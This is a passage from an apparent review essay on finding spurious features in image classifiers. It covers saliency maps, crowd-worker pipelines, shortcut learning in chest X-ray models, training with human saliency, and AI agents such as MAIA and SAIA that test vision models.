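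| Low overlap | The surroundings were enough, such as a helmet for "snowmobile" | Something else drew the model away, such as a church behind a moped |

The bottom left cell is the most valuable because it contains correct answers that the model may have reached for poor reasons. A developer can sort thousands of pictures this way and open only the suspicious ones.

In a half-hour session with Boggust and colleagues, a dermatologist used the tool to examine a skin cancer detection model. The low-overlap group contained many pictures in which the model relied on the surrounding skin or on stray objects that appeared only in pictures of harmless spots. The dermatologist concluded, "I would discard the model." The session involved only one person and one model, but random browsing might not have revealed how often the problem occurred.

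The same session showed the limits of the scores. In some pictures the model used the skin just outside the marked area, which lowers map coverage. The dermatologist thought this might be a strength, because cancer cells can extend beyond the visible edge. A region also marks where the evidence should be, but someone still has to look at the picture to identify what lies outside it, such as a helmet. The scores also depend on how bright a pixel must be to count as highlighted, which the developer has to decide.

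### Who does what

The approaches divide the work differently. In this table, the last column refers to pipelines such as SECA, Scalpel-HS and ARCH.

| Step | Saliency map alone | TCAV | ACE | Shared Interest | Human pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the evidence | Program | Program, but inside the network and not in the picture | Program | Program, from a saliency map | Program, from a saliency map |
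| Naming it | Developer, picture by picture | Developer, in advance | Developer, afterwards | Developer, for anything outside the region | Workers |
| Judging it | Developer | Developer | Developer | Program, against a region that people marked | Workers, or the developer with SECA |
| Counting it | Developer | Program | Program | Program | Program |
| Repeating the test after retraining | Read new maps | Rerun with the same examples | Rerun, then name the new groups | Rerun with the same regions | Pay for descriptions of the new maps |
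| Cost besides computing | Developer's time | About 30 example pictures per concept | About 50 pictures per class, and time to name the groups | A marked region in every picture | Roughly $400 to $700 for 300 pictures |
| Speed | Seconds or less per map | Typically 500 repeats per concept, all automatic | Automatic until the naming | Automatic once the regions exist | About 40 hours of work or more, shared among workers |

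Workers' main contribution is naming evidence that no one anticipated. TCAV needs the name first, and ACE leaves the developer to find one.

The human pipeline is weakest when a model must be diagnosed repeatedly. A developer who retrains a model five times and orders a new SECA session each time could spend over $2,000 on workers, while TCAV and Shared Interest would reuse what people had already provided. ARCH could save some of this money because its lists of expected mechanisms and its records of what each picture contains do not depend on the model. Only the questions about the saliency maps need new answers.

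### When the map is wrong

SECA, Scalpel-HS and ARCH all inherit errors from the saliency maps they use. Suppose a hospital prints a tag only on X-rays of young children. A model estimates age from the bones and ignores the tag, but SmoothGrad highlights the tag anyway, as it did for the fault-free models in the 2022 study. Every worker correctly reports a highlighted tag. SECA finds the tag in the maps for only one class and gives it the highest possible score. The developer then spends a week removing tags from the training images to fix a fault the model doesn't have.

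The workers in this example made no mistakes, so hiring more of them wouldn't help. If the maps are right about a concept in 70% of pictures and the workers read 98.5% of the maps correctly, their answers will be right about the model roughly 69% of the time. Workers who read every map correctly would raise that to 70%. SECA's tests with added text could not have exposed this kind of false alarm, because the models in those tests did rely on the text.

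Scalpel-HS can also make the opposite error. If the saliency map leaves an oven dark because the score has levelled off, Scalpel-HS will wrongly report that the model missed the oven.

Randomisation is the cheapest check because it takes only a copy of the model with its weights reset and a few dozen pictures, so a developer should do it before hiring anyone. If the copy's saliency maps look like the trained model's, the developer needs a different saliency method. The developer could also include some of the copy's maps in the workers' tasks. If workers describe them the same way as the trained model's maps, their descriptions reflect the pictures and not the model.

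But the hospital tag could survive this check, because the maps might change with the weights and still highlight the tag for no good reason. To catch that, the developer has to edit the pictures and rerun the model, as with the water in the shark pictures. Adebayo and colleagues used such a test in their 2022 study to make sure that their faulty models were faulty and their sound models sound:

spurious score = pictures that switch to the class when the signal is added / pictures tested

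The test uses pictures that lack the signal and that the model assigns to other classes. The developer might paste the tag onto 200 X-rays that the model assigns to older patients. If 180 switch to "young child", the score is 0.9 and the workers' report was right. If only six switch, the score is 0.03 and the map was wrong. The researchers counted a model as faulty above 0.85 and as sound below 0.1. To test a concept that the model supposedly missed, the developer would instead remove it, for example by removing the oven from pictures of kitchens. If the labels change, the model was using the oven.

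This takes a few hundred runs of the model and no further crowd work, but the developer can't start until someone has named the tag or the oven. Large objects such as ovens are hard to remove cleanly from a photograph, so a simulated kitchen may give clearer results than an edited photograph.

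## Does matching human expectations make a model reliable?

A developer can edit pictures to find out whether a model uses the oven to recognise a kitchen, but this doesn't show whether a model that uses ovens is safer to release. Human-computation pipelines assume that a model that relies on the features people expect should fail less on new data. Researchers outside this field often assume something similar. For example, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) gives better performance on unfamiliar data as one reason to measure how closely models resemble people.

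The assumption combines two claims. The first is that unexpected features signal danger, so a developer should worry about a model that recognises conference rooms by their chairs. The second is that expected features signal safety, so a developer can trust a model that recognises kitchens by their ovens. A developer who accepts only the first claim will investigate whatever the workers flag. One who also accepts the second may take the much bigger step of releasing a model because the workers flagged nothing.

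### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Some of the best evidence that unexpected features are dangerous comes from chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but in only 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

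The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random picture with the disease a higher score than a random picture without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on pictures from NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new pictures from those two places, but 0.815 on pictures from Indiana.

The higher figure was inflated, apparently because the network could tell the two hospitals apart. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone, so it did about as well in Indiana as at either hospital it was trained on. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

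To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
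| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on, but none of that gain carried over to images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

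A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the X-ray. A worker who saw the token highlighted on a pneumonia model's saliency map would be right to report it.

Models for detecting COVID-19 had similar trouble. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that its models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* notes that many studies took their images of patients without COVID-19 from a dataset of children aged one to five. A network could do well on such data by telling children from adults.

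These cases show that an unexpected feature can be dangerous, but not how often it is. Researchers write papers about shortcuts that fail, but have less reason to investigate an odd feature that works everywhere.

### Signals that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that a network can predict labels from patterns that mean nothing to people. They call a feature useful if it goes with the correct label on average, and robust if it still does after someone makes the most damaging small change allowed to each picture. With *y* = 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and *f*(*x*) for the strength of the feature in picture *x* (scaled to average zero):

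useful: average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above 0

robust: average of the lowest *y* × *f*(*x* + *δ*) is above 0, over all allowed changes *δ*

A useful feature that isn't robust helps with ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse it with a change too small for a person to notice.

To find out how much such features can do alone, the researchers altered the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes. They changed each picture almost imperceptibly so that an existing network gave it a different label, then treated that label as correct. In one version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so all the dog pictures might be labeled "cat" although they still plainly showed dogs.

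They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels. A network that had learned what dogs look like would have labelled the normal dogs as cats and failed. The new network's accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. In another version, where the wrong labels were chosen at random, accuracy was 63.3%. A network trained normally reached 95.3%.

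The invisible patterns were therefore real properties of the classes, not accidents of the training set. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirms that networks can learn these patterns even when the visible features point to a different label, but adds that some attacks instead exploit quirks of a single network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the patterns are entangled with visible features and may be easier to interpret than they look.

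This disproves the idea that a feature must make sense to people to be predictive. It is weaker evidence against the claim that such features are dangerous, because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures. The hospital shortcut also passed that kind of test. These features are also fragile by definition, at least against deliberate attack.

Patterns that people cannot see pose a greater problem for the claim about safety. Suppose a model recognises dogs partly by such a pattern in the fur. The saliency map highlights the dog's face, the worker types "face", and the report lists an expected feature but misses the pattern. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

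Medical models can also use valid signals that doctors can't see. For instance, networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors hadn't known was possible. A network might predict heart disease from an equally subtle pattern in the retina's blood vessels. An expert worker would see healthy-looking vessels highlighted, find no match on the list of expected features, and flag the model. If the developer then trained the network to ignore the vessels, its predictions would get worse at every hospital.

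The worker's report would be much the same if the network had learned to recognise a particular camera. To tell a valid signal from a camera's signature, the developer needs pictures from clinics that supplied none of the training data, because only the valid signal should still work there.

### The right place, the wrong property

The network could identify the hospital from many parts of the X-ray, not only the metal token. Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of them were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Hospitals use different machines and process their images differently, which can leave traces across the whole image, including the lungs.

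A developer might try to remove the shortcut by cropping each X-ray to the lungs. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* did this for models that distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia, and also removed large age differences between the groups. The models still learned to use differences between the data sources. Possible reasons include an X-ray machine reserved for the COVID-19 ward and the sickest patients lying down for the X-ray.

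A saliency map of such a model could highlight only the lungs. Radiologists would approve of the map, and in ARCH the model could satisfy the expected mechanism in every picture. The workers would have named the right place but not the property the model relied on, as with the white bed that a model used only for its colour. Testing the model on sick and healthy patients photographed by the same machine in the same position would be a better check.

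### Training models to meet expectations

If expected features make models more reliable, training a model to use them should reduce its errors on new kinds of data. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024), in *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, tested this with networks that detect computer-generated faces. They showed 363 crowd workers pairs of faces, one real and one fake, and asked them to pick out the fake and mark the areas that gave it away. Training then minimised

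α × classification error + (1 − α) × mismatch between the model's map and the workers' marks

where α sets how much each part counts. The test included fakes from generators that had supplied no training pictures. These are the results for one of the three networks:

| What guided the training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.528 |
| Labels and an automatic outline of the face | 0.615 |
| Labels and a finer automatic outline | 0.670 |
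| Labels and workers' marks, general settings | 0.619 |
| Labels and workers' marks, settings tuned to the task | 0.714 |

With labels only, the network was barely better than guessing, so the workers' marks helped a lot. But the finer automatic outline produced about three quarters of that gain, which suggests that much of the benefit came simply from focusing the network on the face. The general settings, which Boyd and colleagues recommend for new problems, did no better than the simple outline.

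The networks also improved on chest X-rays, where the marks came from radiologists' eye movements, but only from about 0.73 to 0.76. The test X-rays came from the same database as the training X-rays, so this result is weak evidence of how the networks would perform at new hospitals.

It is also unclear how much the content of written explanations matters. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) gave language models a few worked examples with explanations in the prompt, without retraining the models. Swapping explanations between examples of the same task had mixed effects, while using explanations from a different domain consistently lowered accuracy. Human explanations may therefore help partly by indicating the kind of task, even if the reasons they give are wrong.

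Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption more directly in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They trained networks to detect enlarged hearts and pneumonia on X-rays that had a shortcut built in. For enlarged hearts, the shortcut was the source of the X-ray. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients came from one source and 90% of the healthy ones from another, and the test data reversed this. For pneumonia, the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken.

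Three methods discouraged the networks from using anything outside a marked region. For pneumonia, the region was a box around the diseased area. For enlarged hearts, it was just a circle that left out the edges of the picture. The researchers measured AUC and the overlap between each saliency map and the region.

| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
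|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scramble the pixels outside the region | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Penalise internal changes when those pixels are scrambled | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalise saliency outside the region | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The ordinary pneumonia network had an AUC far below 0.5 because the shortcut it had learned was reversed in the test. The network with the best AUC, 0.68, had slightly lower overlap than the ordinary one, and the network with the best overlap did no better than guessing. Across all their runs on real X-rays, Viviano and colleagues found no link between a network's accuracy and whether its map looked right.

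They conclude that saliency maps are a doubtful way to diagnose poor generalisation. This weakens the claim about safety, since a pipeline uses only the maps. The features themselves may still matter, because steering the pneumonia networks away from everything outside the box did help, and the maps may not have shown the change. The samples were also small and the shifts extreme.

When the researchers removed the shortcut from the pneumonia data, ordinary training scored 0.76, while the steering method that had done best under the shift scored 0.60. A developer who restricts a model to expected features may therefore be reducing its performance for protection that it doesn't need.

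*Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepFuse, a system that lets engineers correct a model's attention by hand. DeepFuse shows saliency maps, suggests better boundaries for the highlighted area and retrains the model on the boundaries the engineer approves. The researchers planted a shortcut in a model that labels people in photographs as male or female by adding a green star to a third of the men's training pictures. In the test, only women's pictures had stars.

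The model was right on 47.6% of the test pictures. Retraining without the engineers' corrections raised this to 79.0%, and retraining with them raised it to an average of 82.95% across 12 engineers. So the corrections added about four points, compared with 31 from retraining alone. The four-point gain is also uncertain, because the researchers compared 12 corrected models with only one uncorrected model.

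By the researchers' measure, the corrected models' attention was reasonable in 89.55% of the test pictures and unreasonable in 10.45%. The models gave the wrong answer in 17.05%. So in at least 6.6% of the pictures, or nearly two fifths of the errors, their attention was reasonable but their answer was wrong.

The most ambitious experiment did not concern individual features. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people who had each looked at sets of three objects and picked the odd one out. They adjusted a large "teacher" model so that its measure of similarity predicted these answers:

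probability that people find a pair most alike = exp(similarity of the pair) / sum of exp(similarity) over all three pairs

The researchers then used the teacher model to judge ten million sets of new pictures, and trained other models to match its judgements. One of these models had placed lizards near plants and fruit of similar colour or texture, but after the training it placed them near other animals.

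The retrained models did better on all four tests in which the new pictures showed different subgroups of the same classes. Their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on natural photographs chosen because models tend to get them wrong. This is the strongest evidence that human judgements can make vision models more reliable, because it covers several kinds of model and many datasets. But the main comparisons are between models before and after retraining, and retraining also passed on what the larger teacher model had already learned, so they don't isolate the contribution of the human answers. Knowing that lizards resemble other animals also doesn't establish which features should identify a lizard.

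Two studies compare existing models instead of retraining them. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) found that models that perform better on new data also represent pictures more like the human visual cortex does. Better training could cause both. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that how easily people can interpret a model's features is strongly linked to how well its broad categories match theirs, but not significantly linked to how closely its attention matches where people look. The study didn't measure reliability, and its statistics imply that the attention result is based on only about six models. Still, like the X-ray experiments, it suggests that attention to the right place is a poor measure of whether a model resembles people in ways that matter.

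The training experiments suggest that matching human expectations can help a model cope with new conditions, particularly when the training data contain a strong shortcut. None of them shows that a developer can skip testing on outside data because the saliency maps look right.

### Whose expectations?

People don't all expect the same things. When Muttenthaler and colleagues showed people three pictures from broadly different categories, their measured agreement on the odd one out was only 62%. The retrained models matched the majority's choice 66% to 69% of the time. They had learned an average view, which many individuals did not share. The researchers warn that human judgements contain contradictions and may differ between cultures, and that matching them perfectly may not be desirable.

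Cultural differences can make an expected feature unsafe. If workers live where nearly every kitchen has an oven, they will approve of a model that relies on ovens to recognize kitchens. It may fail in a country where most people cook on stoves without ovens. The workers had learned a spurious correlation from the homes they knew. A developer should therefore hire at least some workers from the places where people will use the model.

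Experts can see problems that neither crowd workers nor a test at another hospital would reveal. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. This could work at every hospital, since they all use tubes, but the network would miss patients who haven't been treated yet. A crowd worker might reasonably accept the tube as a sign of a collapsed lung, while a doctor would know that it appears only after someone has made the diagnosis.

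Expertise in the task isn't always necessary. Boyd and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were no better than chance at spotting generated faces. Crowd workers' marks still improved the networks when the researchers kept only the marks from correct answers. Experts can also be wrong about signals that nobody has studied, so they can't settle every disagreement. If two radiologists disagree about whether a feature is valid, images from other hospitals are better evidence than a third radiologist's vote.

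No such test can show whether an accurate feature is also acceptable to use. The organisation that releases the model has to decide whose objections count.

Six of the 12 engineers who used DeepFuse said that adjusting attention could be subjective, and the researchers suggest clearer guidelines. These would make the answers more consistent but could hide useful disagreement. Boyd and colleagues averaged everyone's marks, so an area that only one person noticed still counted a little, whereas ARCH's agreement threshold would discard it. If a single radiologist objects to a feature that everyone else accepts, the objection is worth recording and testing with suitable pictures.

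## Can AI models now do the workers' part?

SECA relied on hired workers to name the highlighted parts of saliency maps because the labelling program its designers tried in 2021 was too coarse. Balayn and colleagues concluded that this work "cannot currently be automated".

That obstacle has gone, because current AI models can take a picture and a question together and answer in ordinary sentences. They can, for example, name the stripe on an ambulance and give its colour. A developer who wants to use one instead of workers has to find out how often it is right, and whether it makes mistakes on the same pictures as the model being tested.

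### A search with no workers

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, built a search for errors from two existing models. Imagen draws pictures from text, and Flamingo describes pictures in words. The search has five steps:

1. Imagen draws many pictures from a simple prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)".
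2. The program runs the classifier on them, keeps the serious errors and groups similar ones.
3. Flamingo describes the errors in a few short sentences, for example "it is on a yellow flower".
4. Imagen draws new pictures from the description, and the program measures whether the classifier now fails more often.
5. The program tries each sentence separately and drops adjectives, to find a shorter description that still causes failures.

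The prompt used to generate each picture is also its correct label, so nobody has to label the pictures. When people are paid for each label, a search is limited to hundreds or perhaps thousands of labels. This search generated 9.1 million pictures of Persian cats to collect 20 that a standard network mistook for snow leopards.

| Picture | Mistaken for | Error rate, plain prompt | Description the program found | Error rate with it |
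|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | Snow leopard | 0.00022% | The background is green | 0.0032% |
| Fly | Bee | 0.0014% | It is on a flower | 0.72% |
| Crayfish | Chain-link fence | 0.00047% | It is in a net | 1.73% |

The mistake is 497 times as common with the flower and 3,721 times as common with the net, but these ratios are large mainly because the errors were so rare to begin with. The network still made no serious error of any kind on about 96% of the flies on flowers.

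Imagen may also have caused some of the errors. It drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time even when the prompt was unambiguous, which is more often than the network mistook flies on flowers for bees. If Imagen associates flowers with bees, it may sometimes draw a bee when asked for a fly, and the network would then be right to label it a bee. Wiles and colleagues therefore tried real photographs from a web search, 30 for each description. Adding a flower to the search raised the number of flies mistaken for bees from none to two, and adding a net raised the number of crayfish mistaken for fences from none to four. The two fly errors could easily be chance, but the four crayfish errors are more convincing evidence of a real effect.

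The search also missed snow, the obvious explanation for the cat errors. When the researchers used Imagen to generate pictures of a Persian cat walking in the snow, the network labelled them "snow leopard" five times as often as pictures with a green background, and its rate of serious errors of all kinds rose to 8.15%. The program had not found this because Imagen seldom puts a Persian cat in snow unless the prompt mentions it, but a person who knows where snow leopards live might have suggested it.

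### A person who steers

In adaptive testing, a person makes that kind of suggestion and AI does the searching. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for this called AdaVision. The user types a topic such as "stop sign", and the program finds matching pictures in a collection of five billion and runs the classifier on them. The user marks a few results as right, wrong or off topic, and the program looks for more pictures like the failures.

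It does this with CLIP, a model that turns both text and pictures into lists of numbers that it can compare. Let *t* be the list for the topic's name, *f* a random blend of the lists for up to three pictures, chosen mainly from the failures, and *α* the angle between *t* and *f*. The next search uses

query = [sin((1 − *λ*)*α*) × *f* + sin(*λα*) × *t*] / sin *α*

where *λ* is a random number between 0 and 1. At 1 the program searches for the topic alone, at 0 for pictures resembling the failures, and in between for a mixture. A small classifier learns from the user's marks and puts likely failures at the top, so the user can skip pictures that probably passed. When a topic runs dry, the language model GPT-3 suggests new ones in reply to prompts such as a request for conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see.

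Forty people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related subject each tested a strong model on one category with AdaVision for 15 to 20 minutes, and on another category with a plain CLIP search for the same time. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. Twelve people found at least two distinct bugs with AdaVision, and one did with the plain search. One bug was that a classifier took kitchen countertops as a sign of a microwave.

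Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with Domino, a program that groups a model's errors and captions each group without help. They collected new pictures for each description and counted how many the classifiers got wrong:

| Source of the description | Failure rate, larger classifier | Failure rate, smaller classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the object only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, two versions | 7.3% and 8.6% | 20.4% and 25.5% |
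| A person using AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Domino's results leave out captions that made no sense or described the wrong object, such as "a photo of setup by banana". These made up 62% of the captions from one version of Domino and 33% from the other. On the other hand, Domino could learn only from errors in a standard test set, while AdaVision searched billions of pictures, so part of AdaVision's lead comes from its larger supply of pictures and not from the person using it.

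The person's contribution is clearest when a caption makes sense but doesn't identify what the model gets wrong. Domino described one group as a woman on a chair holding a broom, but the larger classifier failed on only 10% of new pictures that fitted the description. An AdaVision user would have seen that the classifier got most of those pictures right and revised the topic.

The failures were also useful for fixing models. The researchers retrained the larger classifier on 600 AdaVision pictures, and its accuracy on new pictures from the same topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, with no loss on the standard test. Retraining on 600 ordinary pictures of the same objects raised it to 82.5%, so about half the gain came from having more pictures of those objects.

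### Agents that run experiments

An AI model can also revise the topic itself if it sees the results. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presents MAIA, which investigates other vision models by writing short programs. It runs on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures. Its tools fetch the 15 pictures that produce the strongest response, draw new pictures, edit existing ones and record results. To test whether part of a network responds to bow ties, MAIA can draw a pet and a child each wearing one, then replace the bow tie with a plain shirt.

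Another tool uses a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe the highlighted parts of a picture. The copy has no record of the earlier experiments, so it can't tailor its description to MAIA's hypothesis. SECA hid the model's prediction from its workers for a similar reason.

Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA with human experts who had the same tools. Both described artificial neurons, which are simulated units that respond to a known concept, such as stripes, or a dog only when there is a leash. Crowd workers then chose which of two descriptions was closer to the true answer. They preferred MAIA's to the experts' 53% of the time, which is close to a tie. The experts described only about 21 of the 85 neurons, so either side might be somewhat better.

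In an experiment closer to a developer's problem, a network learned to recognize four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed tended to appear against one type of background. The test pictures changed these pairings. MAIA examined the 50 most informative units in the network's last layer and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of background. The researchers then retrained the network's final classification step using only those units.

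| Units used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 512, original model | 73.1% |
| 50 most informative | 77.9% |
| 22 chosen by a standard statistical method | 75.7% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |
| 22 chosen statistically, using pictures with balanced backgrounds | 86.5% |

MAIA had no pictures with balanced backgrounds, so this is a good result. But a developer who can collect such pictures may not need an agent. The researchers found that MAIA still needed a person to catch its mistakes. It tended to look for evidence that supported its first idea and to draw conclusions from a few pictures, and the image editor sometimes failed to follow MAIA's instructions.

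SAIA, a newer agent, checks its own conclusions. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it starts much as MAIA does. Suppose it concludes that a model recognises teddy bears by their educational settings. A separate copy of the language model then writes prompts for teddy bears in such settings and elsewhere, an image generator draws them, and the program compares the two groups' scores. If the scores are too close, SAIA studies the exceptions and starts again. In this example, it found that the highest scores went to pictures of a child playing with the bear. It can repeat the cycle up to ten times but usually stops after two to four.

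To measure its success, the researchers built 130 test models with 18 kinds of planted reliance. Each combined an object detector with a second program that lowered the score unless the picture met a condition, such as a beach behind the bird. They scored SAIA's explanations by

predictiveness = pictures on which the explanation correctly predicts a high or low score / all pictures tested

using ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. SAIA beat a version of MAIA with the same tools and language model, and also beat the best of ten independent runs of that version. The margin was not enormous. When GPT-4 compared explanations of strong reliances with the true one, it preferred SAIA's to those of the rival methods about 60% of the time.

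Ten further models each relied on two attributes. SAIA identified both attributes in four of the five models that needed both, such as a wooden bench on a beach, but in only one of the five for which either was enough. The MAIA version never found both. Li and colleagues think SAIA misses the second attribute because it stops once it has a good enough explanation. SECA is less prone to this because its workers name everything a map highlights before anyone has a theory, and a program then tests every concept.

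SAIA also has the advantage over SECA of not using saliency maps, so it can't inherit their errors. If a model ignored the hospital tag on an X-ray, SAIA would compare pictures with and without the tag and find no difference, provided its image generator can draw a convincing X-ray. The researchers warn that it is less dependable on rare or unusual subjects.

SAIA reported that, among models nobody had tampered with, CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom and YOLOv8, a detector used in a driving setting, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. YOLOv8 could therefore miss people crossing elsewhere. Both agents ran on language models that are now well out of date, so versions built on newer models would probably do better.

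These methods are also becoming easier to run. *AnyBottle* (2026), for example, uses a version of MAIA, adapted to models small enough to run on a developer's own computer, to name visual concepts inside a network. The paper tells the agent to prefer small experiments, with one to three prompts or edits at a time, and to conclude after 25 rounds. Small experiments use less computing, but they increase the risk of the hasty conclusions that Rott Shaham and colleagues warned about.

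### Which operations can a model take over?

The agents change how a diagnosis works. A developer who wants to keep a pipeline like ARCH could instead give its individual questions to an AI model. The evidence on how well models answer these questions varies by operation.

**Proposing expected mechanisms.** Models are good at suggesting candidate features. Suresh and colleagues used two models to lengthen people's lists of features, and AdaVision's users relied on GPT-3 for ideas. A model could list hundreds of things found in kitchens for almost nothing, but most would not help tell a kitchen from a dining room, so the main task becomes choosing features rather than remembering them.

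**Checking that a concept is present.** Leading models usually answer this sort of question correctly but still make elementary mistakes. For *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in closely related groups of four. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time across repeated tries and related questions, the average fell to 85.8%.

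Much of that fall is expected, because four answers that are each right 97% of the time, independently, are all right only 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, of the time. The score therefore doesn't show whether asking again would help. A model that errs at random would usually answer correctly on the next try, but one that always fails on the same variant would not.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. The questions are harder for models than a typical "is there an oven?", because the researchers chose ones that would be surprising for a leading model to fail. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the previous six months. Still, a model that was 97% accurate would make 150 mistakes in a session of 5,000 yes/no questions. Crowd workers who are 80%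 accurate would make about 75 if the program waited until one answer led by three votes, assuming the workers' errors are independent.

**Naming what a map highlights.** MAIA nearly matched the experts, which is encouraging because its task included describing highlighted regions. But both MAIA and the experts could run experiments before settling on a description. SECA's workers see each map once, and the MAIA study did not test a model under those conditions.

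**Judging relevance.** SAIA reports what a model relies on and leaves people to decide whether that is a fault. A language model could give an opinion, but it may not be stable. *Robots in the City* (2026) had two open models, Qwen and Gemma, choose between pictures with a delivery robot, a humanoid robot or no robot. On repeated trials they made the same choice 81% and 82% of the time, falling to 74% and 75% when the pictures swapped sides. Repeated choices between the two robots matched 92% to 94% of the time, but those between the delivery robot and no robot matched only 52% to 71% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%.

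These were matters of preference, and so is whether a counter is essential to a kitchen. With one extra query, a developer can ask the model again with the pictures in reverse order. If the answer changes, the developer should treat it as undecided.

Cost is the strongest argument for replacing workers. Most direct comparisons with crowd workers use text. In 2023, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli found that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles about 25 percentage points more accurately than workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, judged against trained annotators. It was also more consistent, and each label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of what the workers cost. At that price, 5,000 answers would cost $15, compared with the $1,000 or so estimated earlier for a crowd. Pictures may cost more to process, but even at ten times the price the saving would be large.

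### When the annotator has the same blind spot

A few random mistakes by an AI annotator do little harm, but mistakes on the same pictures that the tested model gets wrong are much worse because they can hide the model's fault.

Suppose 100 pictures of kitchens contain an oven, and the tested model uses the oven in 70 of them and overlooks it in 30. ARCH should report a satisfaction rate of 70%. If an AI annotator misses 20 of the ovens, ARCH leaves out those pictures and calculates the rate from the other 80. If the misses are spread evenly, 56 of the 80 are satisfied and the rate is still 70%. But if all 20 are ovens that the tested model also overlooked, perhaps because they are half hidden or of an unusual design, ARCH leaves out 20 of the 30 failures and the rate rises to 70/80, or 88%.

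Image classifiers share mistakes. Wiles and colleagues collected thousands of generated pictures that one network misclassified. A second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, failed on 78% of them, and a network of another design failed on 77%. Three networks that had first trained on a much larger collection still failed on 39% to 61%. Gao and colleagues similarly found that the topics users identified while testing one of two classifiers were also hard for the other.

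These comparisons are between classifiers trained on much the same pictures, so they don't show how many of a classifier's errors a large vision-language model would share. *Humanity's First Exam* provides some evidence that large models share errors with one another. Models from several companies failed the same easy questions, including the one about the mugs, so a vote among different companies' models offers less protection than it seems to. But the exam's designers were looking for surprising failures, which makes shared errors look more common than they are.

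An AI annotator can also share people's habitual associations. Some of SAIA's test models relied on unusual combinations, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly when a man wore the apron. SAIA's explanations predicted the behaviour of these models less well than that of models with the familiar bias. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's biases narrowed the ideas it considered. Checking its conclusions against new pictures helped but did not eliminate the difference. The study did not test human workers, who might well overlook the same combinations.

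### Crowd workers who ask a model

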